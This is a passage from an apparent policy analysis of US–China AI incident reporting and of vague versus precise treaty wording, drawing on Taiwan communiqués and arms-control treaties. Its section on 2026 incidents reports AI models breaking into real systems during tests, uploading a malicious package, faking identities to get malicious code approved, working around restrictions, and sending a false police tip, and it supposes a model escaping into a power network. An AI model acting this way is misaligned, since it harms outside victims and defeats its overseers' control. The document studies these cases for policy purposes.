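But the framework also uses *shikong* for the danger that extremists will learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case, people still fully control the model, but they have lost control of the knowledge. Most English-speaking researchers would call this misuse. Two Chinese ministries used similar language in October 2026, when they justified export controls on AI as a way to address the risk that the technology could escape control or spread improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

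English usage varies too. Stix and colleagues found that nuclear regulators use "loss of control" for radioactive material that has gone missing, which resembles the wider Chinese sense. The difference would matter if hackers stole an American model and used it for fraud. A Chinese official could reasonably say that the technology was out of control, but under the international definition it would not be, because the thieves would control it.

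It is less clear that official Chinese usage of *shikong* in AI texts covers social or political disorder. The Chinese government does worry about such disorder. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that its spy chief warned in September 2026 that AI could fuel information and "cognitive" warfare against the government. But Chinese documents usually treat such dangers under other headings, such as "information content", which Sheehan and Singer mention as a separate and older concern of the Communist Party. The narrower reading of *shikong* is therefore better in a text about AI.

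A Chinese official could still defend the wider reading by citing the word's ordinary meaning. Suppose an American chatbot spreads a false report of a bank failure, and crowds gather outside the bank's branches in Chongqing. The official could call this *shikong* and ask why the United States had sent no warning. An American official could reply that the chatbot had done what its users asked, so nobody had lost control of it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the framework exists in Chinese and English, and a US–China text would probably need both languages too. Negotiators could easily take "loss of control" and *shikong* for an exact match, which would make this dispute hard to foresee.

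### The break-ins of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

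Anthropic's incidents seem partly accidental, because the models had orders to attack and a human error gave them real targets. Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The label of misuse fits least well, since nobody seems to have wanted to harm the victims. However, a victim sees only an intrusion from computers that an American company uses, and the victim's government could easily mistake this for a deliberate attack.

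The break-ins do not meet the international definition, because nothing public suggests that the companies struggled to stop their models. The Senate bill would cover at least the four involving Anthropic's models, because those models went beyond the scope the testers intended. The EU definition is harder to apply, because the models in one sense followed directions, but the testers could not rely on them to stop when the targets turned out to be real.

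According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, an Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. SB 53 requires reports of some deception by models, but only when they deceive their developer, and this model deceived outsiders. The article also mentions an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal in June.

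On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most of these cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. The police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

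At least one possible case involves a Chinese model. Treasury Secretary Bessent told Axios that the model, Kimi, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. His remarks don't make clear whether someone had set it up to do this. If someone had, the event was a leak or misuse; otherwise, it could count as loss of control under the looser definitions.

| Event | International definition | EU definition | Senate bill | Another plausible label |
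|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during tests | No | Disputable | Yes, at least for Anthropic's | Accident, or attack in the victim's eyes |
| Fake identities | No | Disputable | Depends on the model's instructions | Deception |
| False police tip | No | Probably | Yes | Accident |
| Kimi data | No | Depends on who set it up | Depends on who set it up | Data leak or misuse |

### What the incident channel might cover

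In September the two governments agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents ("SI incidents" in the American text), but they did not promise to use it. Either government could help set up the channel, stay silent about every incident, and still claim to have complied with the September texts. A week after the summit, Brown reported that Bessent still planned to propose a process for the two governments to notify each other "if something goes wrong with AI", which suggests that the September texts had not created one.

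A defender of a wider reading could answer that a channel nobody uses has no purpose, so the texts must imply some duty to give warning. This is reasonable, but the two governments have published very little that would show how far such a duty extends. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) described the Chinese statement as one page long and "light on details".

Bessent's descriptions are the best evidence of what the channel is for, but they have varied. Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) reports that before the summit the United States had proposed a mechanism for incidents that could affect national security. In early October, Bessent's description required only that something had gone wrong. On 10 November he spoke of alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

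Neither government had to report any of the 2026 events through the channel. Most of them happened before the promise, and the two sides were still setting up the channel in November. If the same events happened once it was working, the answer would depend on which of Bessent's descriptions applied:

- In the break-ins, something had clearly gone wrong, but the United States could dispute that they were serious or affected national security, particularly if no victim was Chinese.
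- The malicious package is the strongest case for a warning, because programmers in China could have downloaded it from the public repository.
- The false police tip would hardly count as serious, and it had no obvious connection with China.
- The Kimi incident might affect Chinese national security, but the data had gone to an American company, so the Americans may have been better placed to give the warning.

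EconoTimes describes the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving "its models". Under that wording, China would have the duty to warn about Kimi, even if it had not yet noticed the leak. However, "its models" could mean all models from companies in that country, or only the models that the government itself runs.

Suppose that in 2028 an American company's model escapes from a test, spends six hours inside the network of a Chinese power company and reads its maintenance files. The company stops the model and tells the White House, which decides not to call Beijing. When China finds out, an American official could give several defences:

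- The model damaged nothing, so the incident was not serious.
- An engineer had connected the wrong cable, so this was a human accident and not an AI incident.
- The model belonged to a private company and was not one of the government's models.
- The government was still investigating, and the texts set no deadline.

The first defence is weak, since an intruder in a power network is alarming even if it only reads files. The others are harder to dismiss, and the official needs only one to succeed. China could use the same defences after an incident with a Chinese model. If the model belonged to an army, either government could also argue that the two militaries should handle the matter, as they are working on a separate agreement about crisis communications.

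Silence is also harder to notice than Norland's launchers. If China had a 30% chance of tracing the intrusion to an American model, and there were a 10% chance that others would then agree that the United States should have called, *p* would be 0.03. The United States would gain from staying silent whenever the benefit exceeded 3% of the penalty.

A government may also stay silent because it does not know that an incident has happened. The American government reviews new models only if companies volunteer them, and Bessent told Axios that the people at the laboratories have to accept responsibility. After an incident like the one in Philadelphia, officials might hear nothing for two months because the developer had not noticed it either. China could not tell from the silence whether American officials were hiding an incident or had never heard of it.

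### A shared fear and a shared trigger

Some people consider loss of control the most promising subject for a US–China agreement. Neither government wants to lose control of its own AI systems, so each gives up less by promising to prevent this than by limiting missiles it wants to have. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026, *Ahead of Beijing*) made this case to researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. They described the risk as AI becoming too autonomous and capable for people to "reliably oversee and correct", and concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. Lim and Kok (2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) report that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, though mistrust remains an obstacle.

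The Wire China reports, citing the American press, that unexpected behaviour by AI systems was one of three AI topics planned for the Beijing summit in May. Bessent told Axios that he discussed uncontrolled AI agents with Vice Premier He Lifeng in September.

The fear may be less widely shared than this suggests. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese-backed media called an American executive's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States. Both governments have since softened their language.

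Even if both governments sincerely fear losing control of an AI system, that would not settle when one has to call the other. Both most plainly fear a system that nobody can stop. If that happened, each would want the other's help and would probably call without having promised to. A promise matters more for smaller events like those of 2026. A government that reports one may embarrass one of its companies, reveal what its models can do and draw blame from the other side. It would therefore have a reason to read "serious" narrowly, while the country whose systems the model had entered would have a reason to read it broadly.

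A very low threshold would not solve this. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", and officials who received an alert every time a chatbot disobeyed would soon stop reading the alerts. But if the threshold were as strict as the international definition, neither government would have had to report any of the 2026 events, even though details of the break-ins could have helped the other country's engineers avoid the same mistake.

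## When is vague wording better than precise wording or no agreement?

Negotiators who cannot agree on when a government must report an AI incident can leave the threshold undefined or drop the promise. Defenders of vague wording argue that it lets rivals reach an agreement at all, that it covers conduct nobody foresaw, and that it removes the clear line a party could stop just short of. The last two arguments come from domestic law, where a judge decides what a vague term means. They are much weaker when governments judge their own conduct.

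### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "do not drive faster than 90 kilometres an hour", from standards, such as "do not drive at an unreasonable speed". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) treats this as a difference in timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges whether a particular driver went too fast.

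Precise rules usually take more work to write than vague standards, because lawmakers must settle the details in advance, but less work to apply, because people don't have to guess what a court would decide. Suppose a rule takes 100 hours to write and 1 hour each time someone applies it, while a standard takes 20 hours to write and 5 hours each time. After 20 cases both have taken 120 hours, and from then on the rule takes less work overall. A standard therefore suits events that are rare and differ from one another.

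AI incidents fit that description fairly well. A list of reportable events drawn up in 2023 would probably have left out a model sending the police a false tip about a murder, but the word "incident" can cover it. World trade law has used a similar approach. According to Downs and colleagues, the drafters of the postwar trade agreement GATT let a country complain that it had lost a benefit it expected from the agreement, even if the text did not prohibit the conduct responsible. A panel heard the case, although for decades either party could block its findings.

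In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its details from how detailed it is. A standard can become quite detailed if courts decide enough cases under it. No court hears cases between the United States and China about "human control" or "AI incidents", so those terms will not become more detailed in this way. Each government interprets them itself and can change its interpretation later.

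States seem to understand that vague terms need a judge to interpret them. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) cites a finding that the vaguer an international agreement is, the more likely it is to give an international body authority over disputes. The whaling exemption for "scientific research" constrained Japan only once a court could decide what it meant.

Vague wording can also discourage conduct close to the limit of what is allowed. A driver may feel free to do 89 in fog if the posted limit is 90, but slows down if the rule bans "unreasonable" speeds and they might have to defend theirs. Banks would have found their 364-day guarantees less attractive if the accord had covered "long" guarantees and a regulator had decided what that meant. But vague wording deters such conduct only if the risk of condemnation is high enough, which it was not for Norland's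 launchers.

### "Acknowledges" in two languages

The argument that vague wording lets rivals agree at all applies even when there is no judge to interpret the agreement. "Constructive ambiguity" is diplomats' term for deliberately choosing words that each side can read its own way. The best-known US–China example concerns Taiwan, which the People's Republic of China claims but has never governed.

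When President Nixon visited China in 1972, the United States still recognized the rival government on Taiwan as the government of all China and had a treaty to defend the island. In the Shanghai Communiqué, issued at the end of the visit, the United States said that it "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and that it "does not challenge that position" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan*, 2025).

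The two countries established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979 with a second communiqué. In the English text (American Institute in Taiwan, *Joint Communique*, 1979), the United States "recognizes" the People's Republic as China's sole legal government but only "acknowledges the Chinese position" on Taiwan. Acknowledging a position can mean accepting it or only noting that someone holds it, and American governments have always said they meant the second.

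The Chinese text makes the distinction between "acknowledges" and "recognizes" harder to see. In 1972 the Chinese verb for "acknowledges" was *renshidao* (认识到), which means roughly "to be aware". In 1979 it was *chengren* (承认), which can mean "acknowledge", "admit" or "recognize". The Chinese text also uses *chengren* where the English says the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing.

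Senior American officials had not checked the translation. In *A translation problem in the Joint Communique*, Michel Oksenberg (1979) explained to his superior at the White House that they had worked entirely from the English during the hectic final days. An American diplomat in Beijing noticed the change late on 15 December, the day of the announcement, but his office did not alert Washington. Chinese officials had assured the office that the change made no difference, and several dictionaries supported this.

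Oksenberg prepared three replies in case anyone objected: both sides had negotiated from the English text; the United States had signed nothing, and the English text expressed the American view; and Britain had accepted *chengren* in its own communiqué with China while translating it as "acknowledge". James Lee writes in *The One-China Policy* (2021) that *chengren* is closer to "recognizes" and that the two versions therefore express different American positions. The United States still treats the English version as binding.

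This wording let the two countries exchange ambassadors in March 1979 without settling who owned Taiwan. A precise sentence would have required one of them to give way, which neither was willing to do, so the realistic alternative was no communiqué, or one that left Taiwan out. Other factors also helped. According to PBS, Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger went significantly further towards China's position in private than in the 1972 text. Both governments also wanted an ally against the Soviet Union.

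The communiqués left several disputes unresolved, including one over American arms sales to Taiwan, which the negotiators set aside in 1978. In a third communiqué, in 1982, the United States stated that these sales would not exceed the level of recent years and that it intended to reduce them gradually. But it set no end date, and President Reagan had already authorized officials to tell Taiwan that it would not set one. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, reports that in September 2026 a White House review was holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion.

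A package of that size is very hard to reconcile with a ceiling based on sales around 1980. The usual American defence is that the promise depended on China's policy of seeking a peaceful resolution. The 1982 text mentions that policy just before the promise but does not explicitly make it a condition. If the purpose was to wind down the sales, American conduct since then is a good candidate for compliant defection, at least with respect to the vague promise to reduce them "gradually".

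Another dispute is over the "unofficial relations" that the United States may keep with Taiwan. In 2021 Taiwan wanted to rename its Washington office, the "Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office". Lee argued that replacing "Taipei" with "Taiwan" would fit the communiqué, but that also dropping "Economic and Cultural" would be much more provocative because the shorter name implies a full range of relations.

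Officials have to choose their words carefully to preserve the ambiguity. In Brookings' *One China Policy Primer* (2017), Richard Bush advised the first Trump administration to refer to "our One-China policy" and never to the "One-China principle", which is China's term. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States "does not support" Taiwan's independence, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China-U.S. relations generally stable, positive* (2026). That fits the American position as Lee describes it, neither supporting nor opposing independence. If Trump had said "opposes", he would have moved towards China's position.

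The Taiwan wording has lasted more than four decades, but it had advantages that AI promises lack. Both governments were content to postpone the question of Taiwan's status. Each could see most of what the other did, because arms sales and official visits are hard to hide. And each kept its armed forces ready, so neither government's safety depended on how the other read "acknowledges".

### How wording affects what states do

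One successful case cannot show whether vague terms generally change behaviour. Their effect is hard to measure because negotiators tend to use vague wording for the hardest issues. If states then neglect the vague provisions, the reason may be the difficulty of the issue rather than the wording.

Linos and Pegram's *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016) avoids much of this problem by studying the Paris Principles, a non-binding UN text on national human rights institutions (public bodies, such as commissions, that monitor a government's conduct). Fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days in 1991. A working group of four drafted the principles behind the scenes, and the full meeting adopted them on the last day without debate. The drafters had little time or reason to save firm wording for the easy provisions. They also knew little about Latin American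 ombudsmen, so they often worded safeguards typical of those bodies weakly or left them out.

Linos and Pegram then checked which of 22 safeguards appeared in the founding rules of institutions in 107 countries. The principles recommended some of these safeguards firmly, mostly with "shall", recommended others flexibly, mostly with "may", and left out the rest. Among institutions founded after the meeting, the estimated probability of including a safeguard was 74% if the principles recommended it firmly, 55% if they did not mention it, and no higher than that if they recommended it flexibly.

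Flexible wording may even have done harm in authoritarian states. Institutions founded there before 1991 had a 64% chance of including a safeguard that the principles later recommended in flexible terms, compared with 44% for those founded afterwards. The figure hardly changed in democracies. Linos and Pegram suggest that a government willing to do only a limited amount concentrates on the firmly worded items, which critics can easily check, and cuts back on the rest. They expect similar behaviour in arms control among states with many hostile neighbours.

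The fall among authoritarian states is the less certain result, because the study compared different countries before and after the meeting, and only 30 of them were authoritarian. The study also measured what governments wrote into the institutions' founding rules, and the institutions may have behaved differently. It counted optional and conditional terms as "flexible" wording, along with vague ones. Still, it is the best available evidence against the idea that a weak promise has the same effect as a firm one, only smaller.

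Koremenos and Hong are more favourable to vagueness. Trained coders rated a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection from very vague to very precise, mainly by how easily someone could tell whether a state was complying. About 39% of the human rights agreements were somewhat or very vague, compared with 19% of the security agreements and 2% of the economic ones.

The researchers explain the pattern by what happens when parties read a term differently. Suppose two states agree to abolish child labour, but one counts everyone under 18 as a child and the other counts only those under 15. Both still prefer this to having no agreement. But if two superpowers simply agree to "reduce ballistic weapons", the one that cuts more may end up worse off than with no agreement. In the researchers' statistical analysis, agreements were much more likely to be precise when the parties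 had to settle on one specific outcome than when they disagreed over terms but could accept different versions. After the researchers accounted for this and for the number of parties, human rights agreements were no longer significantly vaguer than security agreements.

Koremenos (2016), in *(Im)precision and reservations*, concludes that vagueness can be a rational choice for states that do want to cooperate. But the sample consists of treaties and shows how states draft them, not which wording works. It does not include political commitments like the American and Chinese statements on AI.

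Even so, the distinction is useful for AI. If both countries promise to test whether models can help make biological weapons, both are safer than before even if one tests more strictly. A promise to limit military AI is more like the promise to reduce missiles, because the country that interprets it more strictly may fall behind.

A good record of compliance would not show that vague promises work, because the states may have promised little. Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. SALT II was shallow by that measure, since it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons may be even shallower. Neither government is known to have planned to let AI decide on a launch, so both could comply without changing anything.

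Precise and ambitious terms do not guarantee compliance. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers weighed almost 36,000. The US Navy relied on a clause that allowed an extra 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack, although Downs and colleagues count the ships among the treaty's compliance problems. The treaty also left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which made it harder to judge whether Japan was fortifying its Pacific islands. Downs and colleagues point out that undefined terms cannot explain why many ships exceeded clear limits.

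### Modest talks or firm limits

American analysts disagree about how much to seek from China on AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), written in July before the Washington summit, makes the least ambitious proposal. It calls for technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share methods for testing models and reducing risks. They would cover cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and errors that could damage critical infrastructure.

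In this arrangement each side would adopt whatever methods it found useful, regardless of what the other did or conceded. MacCarthy and Schonander read the Lima statement this way. Each country had its own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and they negotiated when and where to announce it. Governments can't defect from promises they haven't made, so this is mainly a case for making fewer promises rather than vaguer ones. MacCarthy and Schonander do suggest that the two sides might promise to contact each other about an "extraordinary or urgent" development. That phrase would cause the same arguments as "serious incident".

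Others want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official cited by MacCarthy and Schonander, favours safety agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom they also cite, hopes the two governments can define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines could come later, once regular contact has built some trust.

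Harding, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, doubts that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify will meaningfully constrain China. He argued before the September summit that the United States should judge it by whether China carried out earlier commitments. He cited as a warning China's May agreement to buy farm goods, because its soybean buying had picked up only in the previous few weeks. His objection also applies to precise promises, such as the exact limit in the SS-25 dispute, which the United States could not verify.

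The strongest reason to worry about undefined pledges is that they may create false confidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that an American model will break into a Chinese power network and do damage worth 50, for an average loss of 10. China can prevent the damage by spending 4 on extra monitoring, and a timely American warning would also prevent it. If China expects the United States to give a warning 90% of the time, its average loss without monitoring is only 1, so it cancels the monitoring. If warnings actually come only 30% of the time, its average loss is 7, more than the 4 it would have spent on monitoring without the promise.

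The numbers in this example are invented, but they show what the worry depends on. The promise does harm only if China cancels the monitoring and the United States gives fewer than 60% of the warnings. If China keeps the monitoring, it loses nothing from a vague promise and may still benefit from an occasional warning. Neither government appears to have given up any precaution because of the September texts, so the texts have probably created little false confidence so far.

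### Do vague promises become firmer?

SALT II offers some support for using vague pledges as a first step, because it defined "heavy" missiles, a term SALT I had left undefined. But the new definition counted the SS-19 as light, which suited the Soviet Union, the state that had exploited the vagueness.

Other texts have not become firmer. The Taiwan wording is no clearer now than in 1979, and the duty of human control in the UN draft on autonomous weapons weakened as the talks went on. Koremenos and Hong expect vague human rights agreements to become more precise as shared norms take hold. That seems plausible for AI testing, where experts could learn from each other what makes a good test. It is less plausible for weapons, because a government that benefits from a vague term has little reason to clarify it.

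### When each approach makes sense

An informal exchange makes most sense where neither government gains much by holding back and neither depends on what the other provides. A vague promise can be useful if the two governments would mostly keep it anyway, or if outsiders can see what each does. Harding's scepticism is best justified where a government could gain a lot by cheating, is unlikely to be caught, and someone gives up a weapon or a precaution in return for the promise. The table gives rough judgements of how these conditions apply to five possible promises on AI.

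| Promise | Gain from cheating | Chance of detection | Would the other side rely on it? | Is a vague promise better than none? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share methods for testing models | Small | Low | Hardly | Yes |
| Keep human control of nuclear launches | Small | Very low | Hardly | Yes, slightly |
| Warn of AI incidents | Moderate | Low | Possibly | Yes, if both keep their own defences |
| Keep human control of other weapons | Large in a war | Low | Possibly | Doubtful |
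| Limit the training of frontier models | Large | Moderate for the biggest runs | Yes | No |

For the promise on nuclear launches, the gain is small because a leader has little reason to hand such a decision to AI. That could change if a government feared that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union had that fear in the 1980s and built Perimeter, a system meant to let a small crew in a bunker launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership was dead. A government with the same fear today might want AI to replace the crew, and would then find it hard to keep a promise that is now very easy.

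A limit on training is at the other extreme. Honouring it would slow a government's own companies, so a government would do so only if it expected the other side to slow down too. If "frontier model" were undefined, the other side could keep training and deny that its models qualified. The government that had read the term strictly would then be worse off than with no agreement, like the superpower that cut more of its missiles.

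## What drafting and procedures leave less room for reinterpretation?

A limit on training frontier models would be useful only if both governments read it the same way, and this is partly true of a promise about AI weapons too. Negotiators can use measurements, recorded answers and lists of examples to leave fewer doubtful cases, and they can make it harder for a government to change its reading later. American and Soviet negotiators tried several of these methods on the ABM Treaty, with mixed results.

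### Measurements

Large radars take longer to build than interceptors, so a country that already had them could have added the rest of a nationwide defence quickly. The negotiators therefore set a numerical limit on their capability. Agreed Statement F, in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, forbids phased-array radars (which steer their beams electronically) with a "potential" above three million, with some exceptions. Potential is the radar's average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. A radar with an antenna 20 metres high and 20 metres wide (400 square metres) reaches the limit at 7,500 watts.

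The Soviet defence of the Krasnoyarsk radar depended on the exception for space tracking, not on this number. The drafters could have made the exception measurable too, for example by requiring a space-tracking radar's antenna to point steeply upwards, which satellite photographs could have shown.

Early in 1987 Nitze met Rhinelander, his opponent over the broad reading. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, they agreed that the central issue was what counted as a "component". Nitze described an approach he had discussed with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov. The two countries would list the new technologies, including lasers, particle beams and kinetic interceptors, and set a threshold for each, like the radar limit. They could freely test anything below its threshold. For anything above it, they would agree on what counted as testing "in an ABM mode". They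 would limit sensor tests only if the tests also involved a device for destroying missiles.

Thresholds would have made the Pentagon's "hybrid component" argument largely pointless, because a limit on kinetic interceptors could have applied whatever kind of sensor guided them. But the two governments never agreed on any thresholds. Nitze thought that without them, the treaty did not limit tests of a device until the parties agreed it was a component. Rhinelander wanted to apply a "rule of reason" instead, and gave the example of an airborne sensor that could almost replace a radar.

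### The 1997 demarcation agreements

The United States and Russia did agree on numbers for a related problem. The ABM Treaty forbade giving other weapons the ability to stop "strategic ballistic missiles", but it did not define the term. After Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, the United States wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles and needed to know which defences the treaty allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that in 1972 the two countries had counted a Soviet submarine missile as strategic even though its range was only 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s, China had a regional missile that could fly 3,500 kilometres.

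The United States wanted to classify a defence by the targets that it had hit in tests. Russia also wanted to limit the interceptor's own speed, because it feared that a fast interceptor could stop Russian missiles even if nobody had tested it against one. After almost four years of talks, they signed two main agreements in September 1997, together with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine:

| Interceptor | Limits on test targets | Other limits | Does it comply with the ABM Treaty? |
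|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 km/s | No faster than 5 km/s and no longer in range than 3,500 km | None | Yes, automatically |
| Above 3 km/s | Same | None based in space | Each country judges for itself |

Modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 km/s, so the target limits left a wide gap between the two kinds. The drafters also anticipated some evasions. According to the text from NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear risks, a missile that a party had tested even once against a ballistic target counted as an interceptor in all its launches, so the party could not relabel it as a research rocket.

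The text in FAS (1997) even specifies that speed is measured in coordinates that rotate with the Earth. This could have mattered for the American THAAD interceptor, which reportedly flew at about 2.8 km/s. The ground at the equator moves east at almost 0.5 km/s, so an interceptor flying east there at 2.8 km/s would have exceeded 3 km/s if its speed had been measured in coordinates that don't rotate.

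But the agreements left the harder cases to each government. A fast interceptor that met all the new limits still had to satisfy the older rules, including the 1978 definition of testing "in an ABM mode", whose details remained secret. The parties promised to consult about such systems. The Clinton administration maintained this promise gave Russia no veto, while some Russian observers thought it required Russia's agreement before deployment. The rule for slower interceptors relied on "demonstrated" speed, so a country could have met it by testing a faster interceptor below its full speed. A promise that classified AI models by test scores would have the same weakness if developers could hide a model's abilities during testing.

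The agreements never entered into force. Clinton had promised to submit them to the Senate after Russia's parliament approved another arms treaty, START II. It did so in April 2000, but he never submitted them. Many Republicans opposed the agreements because they would have prolonged a treaty that Republicans wanted to end. The definitions became irrelevant when the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002.

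### Recorded answers and joint commissions

An easier method is to ask the other side what a term means and write down the answer. In January 1972 the American delegation asked whether the Soviet side agreed that the ban on mobile systems ruled out launchers and radars that were not "permanent fixed types". In April the Soviet delegation replied that there was a general common understanding on the matter. The exchange left little room to claim that a launcher on wheels was "fixed", though it did not settle the later dispute about lasers.

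Seeking clarification was less useful when the answer was incomplete. The treaty allowed testing at "current" test ranges, and the Americans named Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, as the only Soviet one. The Soviet delegation answered that there was a common understanding and that each side could identify the other's ranges by its own means, but it did not confirm the list. In 1975 the United States noticed a new missile defence radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, and the Soviet government said there had been a test range there all along.

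The two countries took such disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, which met privately in Geneva. It worked best on problems that both sides could fix without public embarrassment. In 1973 and 1974 a Soviet air-defence radar appeared to be tracking strategic missiles during tests, and the United States raised the matter in the commission in early 1975. The activity soon stopped, and in 1978 the commission agreed on a definition of testing "in an ABM mode", which the treaty had lacked.

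The commission could not decide a case if the two sides disagreed. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, had a similar body. The United States, which believed that Russia had broken the treaty, called a meeting of that body in 2016, but the two sides made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Both sides accepted the 500-kilometre threshold, but Russia later said the disputed missile's range was 480 kilometres, which would put it outside the ban.

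### New START's definitions and notifications

New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a protocol that defined terms such as "deployed" and "heavy bomber". Each missile and bomber also had its own identifying number, and each government notified the other when it moved, converted or destroyed one. The two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, and each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. If SALT had included similar provisions, the argument about the SS-25's throw-weight might have been much shorter.

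Some of New START's definitions were clear only because they simplified. The treaty counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 could carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Nobody could dispute the count, but it was a poor measure of how many weapons the bombers could deliver. The treaty's wording on conversions was still open to dispute. The United States converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons and would not count towards the limits, but Russia complained that it could not confirm the results as the treaty required.

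Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending notifications, but promised to stay within the numerical limits. The treaty's definitions remained, but the United States was much less able to check Russia's forces against them. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### Holding a government to what it told its legislature

The Reagan administration had argued that a president could set aside much of what officials had told the Senate about a treaty. The Senate responded in May 1988 by attaching a condition to its approval of the INF Treaty, by 72 votes to 27. Biden and Ritch, in *The Treaty Power*, give its text. (Joseph Biden, the future president, had sponsored the condition as a senator, and John Ritch worked for the Foreign Relations Committee.)

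The condition requires the United States to interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate approved it. That understanding is based first on the treaty's text and the Senate's resolution, and then on the authoritative statements that the president's representatives made to the Senate about the treaty's meaning. A president who wants a different reading needs the Senate to approve a new treaty or Congress to enact a statute. Under such a rule, Reagan would have found it very hard to adopt a reading that contradicted Melvin Laird's 1972 written answer about space-based lasers.

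In a 1988 letter (Reagan Library), Reagan objected that a treaty could now have one meaning in international law and another in American law. The objection has merit. If an official told the Senate that the treaty banned something the Soviet side had never agreed to ban, the Senate's condition would restrain only the United States. Reagan denied that the Senate could change the president's constitutional powers, but he promised not to change the interpretation his administration had presented.

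The condition has other gaps. Officials may give vaguer answers if they know those answers will bind them. The condition also did not ask for the negotiating record, which Biden and Ritch thought the Senate should normally avoid requesting because negotiators would start writing for an audience. The Senate's review did produce one clarification. In the spring of 1988, both countries confirmed that the INF Treaty covered land-based missiles regardless of their equipment, as NTI notes. This guarded against a repeat of the argument that new technology fell outside a treaty.

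China has no close equivalent. The Standing Committee of its legislature ratifies important treaties and could record what officials told it, but the Communist Party controls both the committee and the legislature. There seems to be no known case of the committee holding China's leaders to an earlier explanation. The best substitute may be a detailed explanation that the Chinese government publishes in Chinese, or a public military regulation that repeats the promise. Foreign governments could cite either, although nobody inside China could use it to overrule the leadership.

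The Senate condition would not help with an American political commitment either, because the Senate does not vote on such commitments. Congress could instead define "human control" in a law, or refuse to fund weapons that do not meet the definition, as it refused to fund tests under the broad reading. In its defence law for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared, but only as a statement of policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2022 law requires the State Department to send Congress the texts of important non-binding agreements, but it exempts those made under Pentagon or intelligence authority, and the Shenzhen promise has no public text.

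### Drafting proposals for AI

MIRI's draft treaty uses limits on computing power to define which systems it covers, and would let a technical body revise those limits. The limits would settle whether a training run was covered, if both sides counted computation the same way. Governments would still have to find the chips and learn what their owners were doing with them.

A body that can update definitions may act slowly, or one member may block it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has lists of dangerous chemicals that its members can amend. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, and members agreed to add Novichoks to the lists in November 2019, the first addition since the convention took effect in 1997. Novichok weapons were already illegal during the delay, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not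 it is listed. An AI agreement that relied only on a compute threshold would not cover dangerous systems below the threshold until members lowered it.

The threshold in an AI agreement could fall by half every year unless both governments agreed to keep it unchanged, so that neither could preserve an outdated number by refusing to meet. A commission of the two countries also seems more realistic than a global one. Stan reports that Kratsios rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control" over AI.

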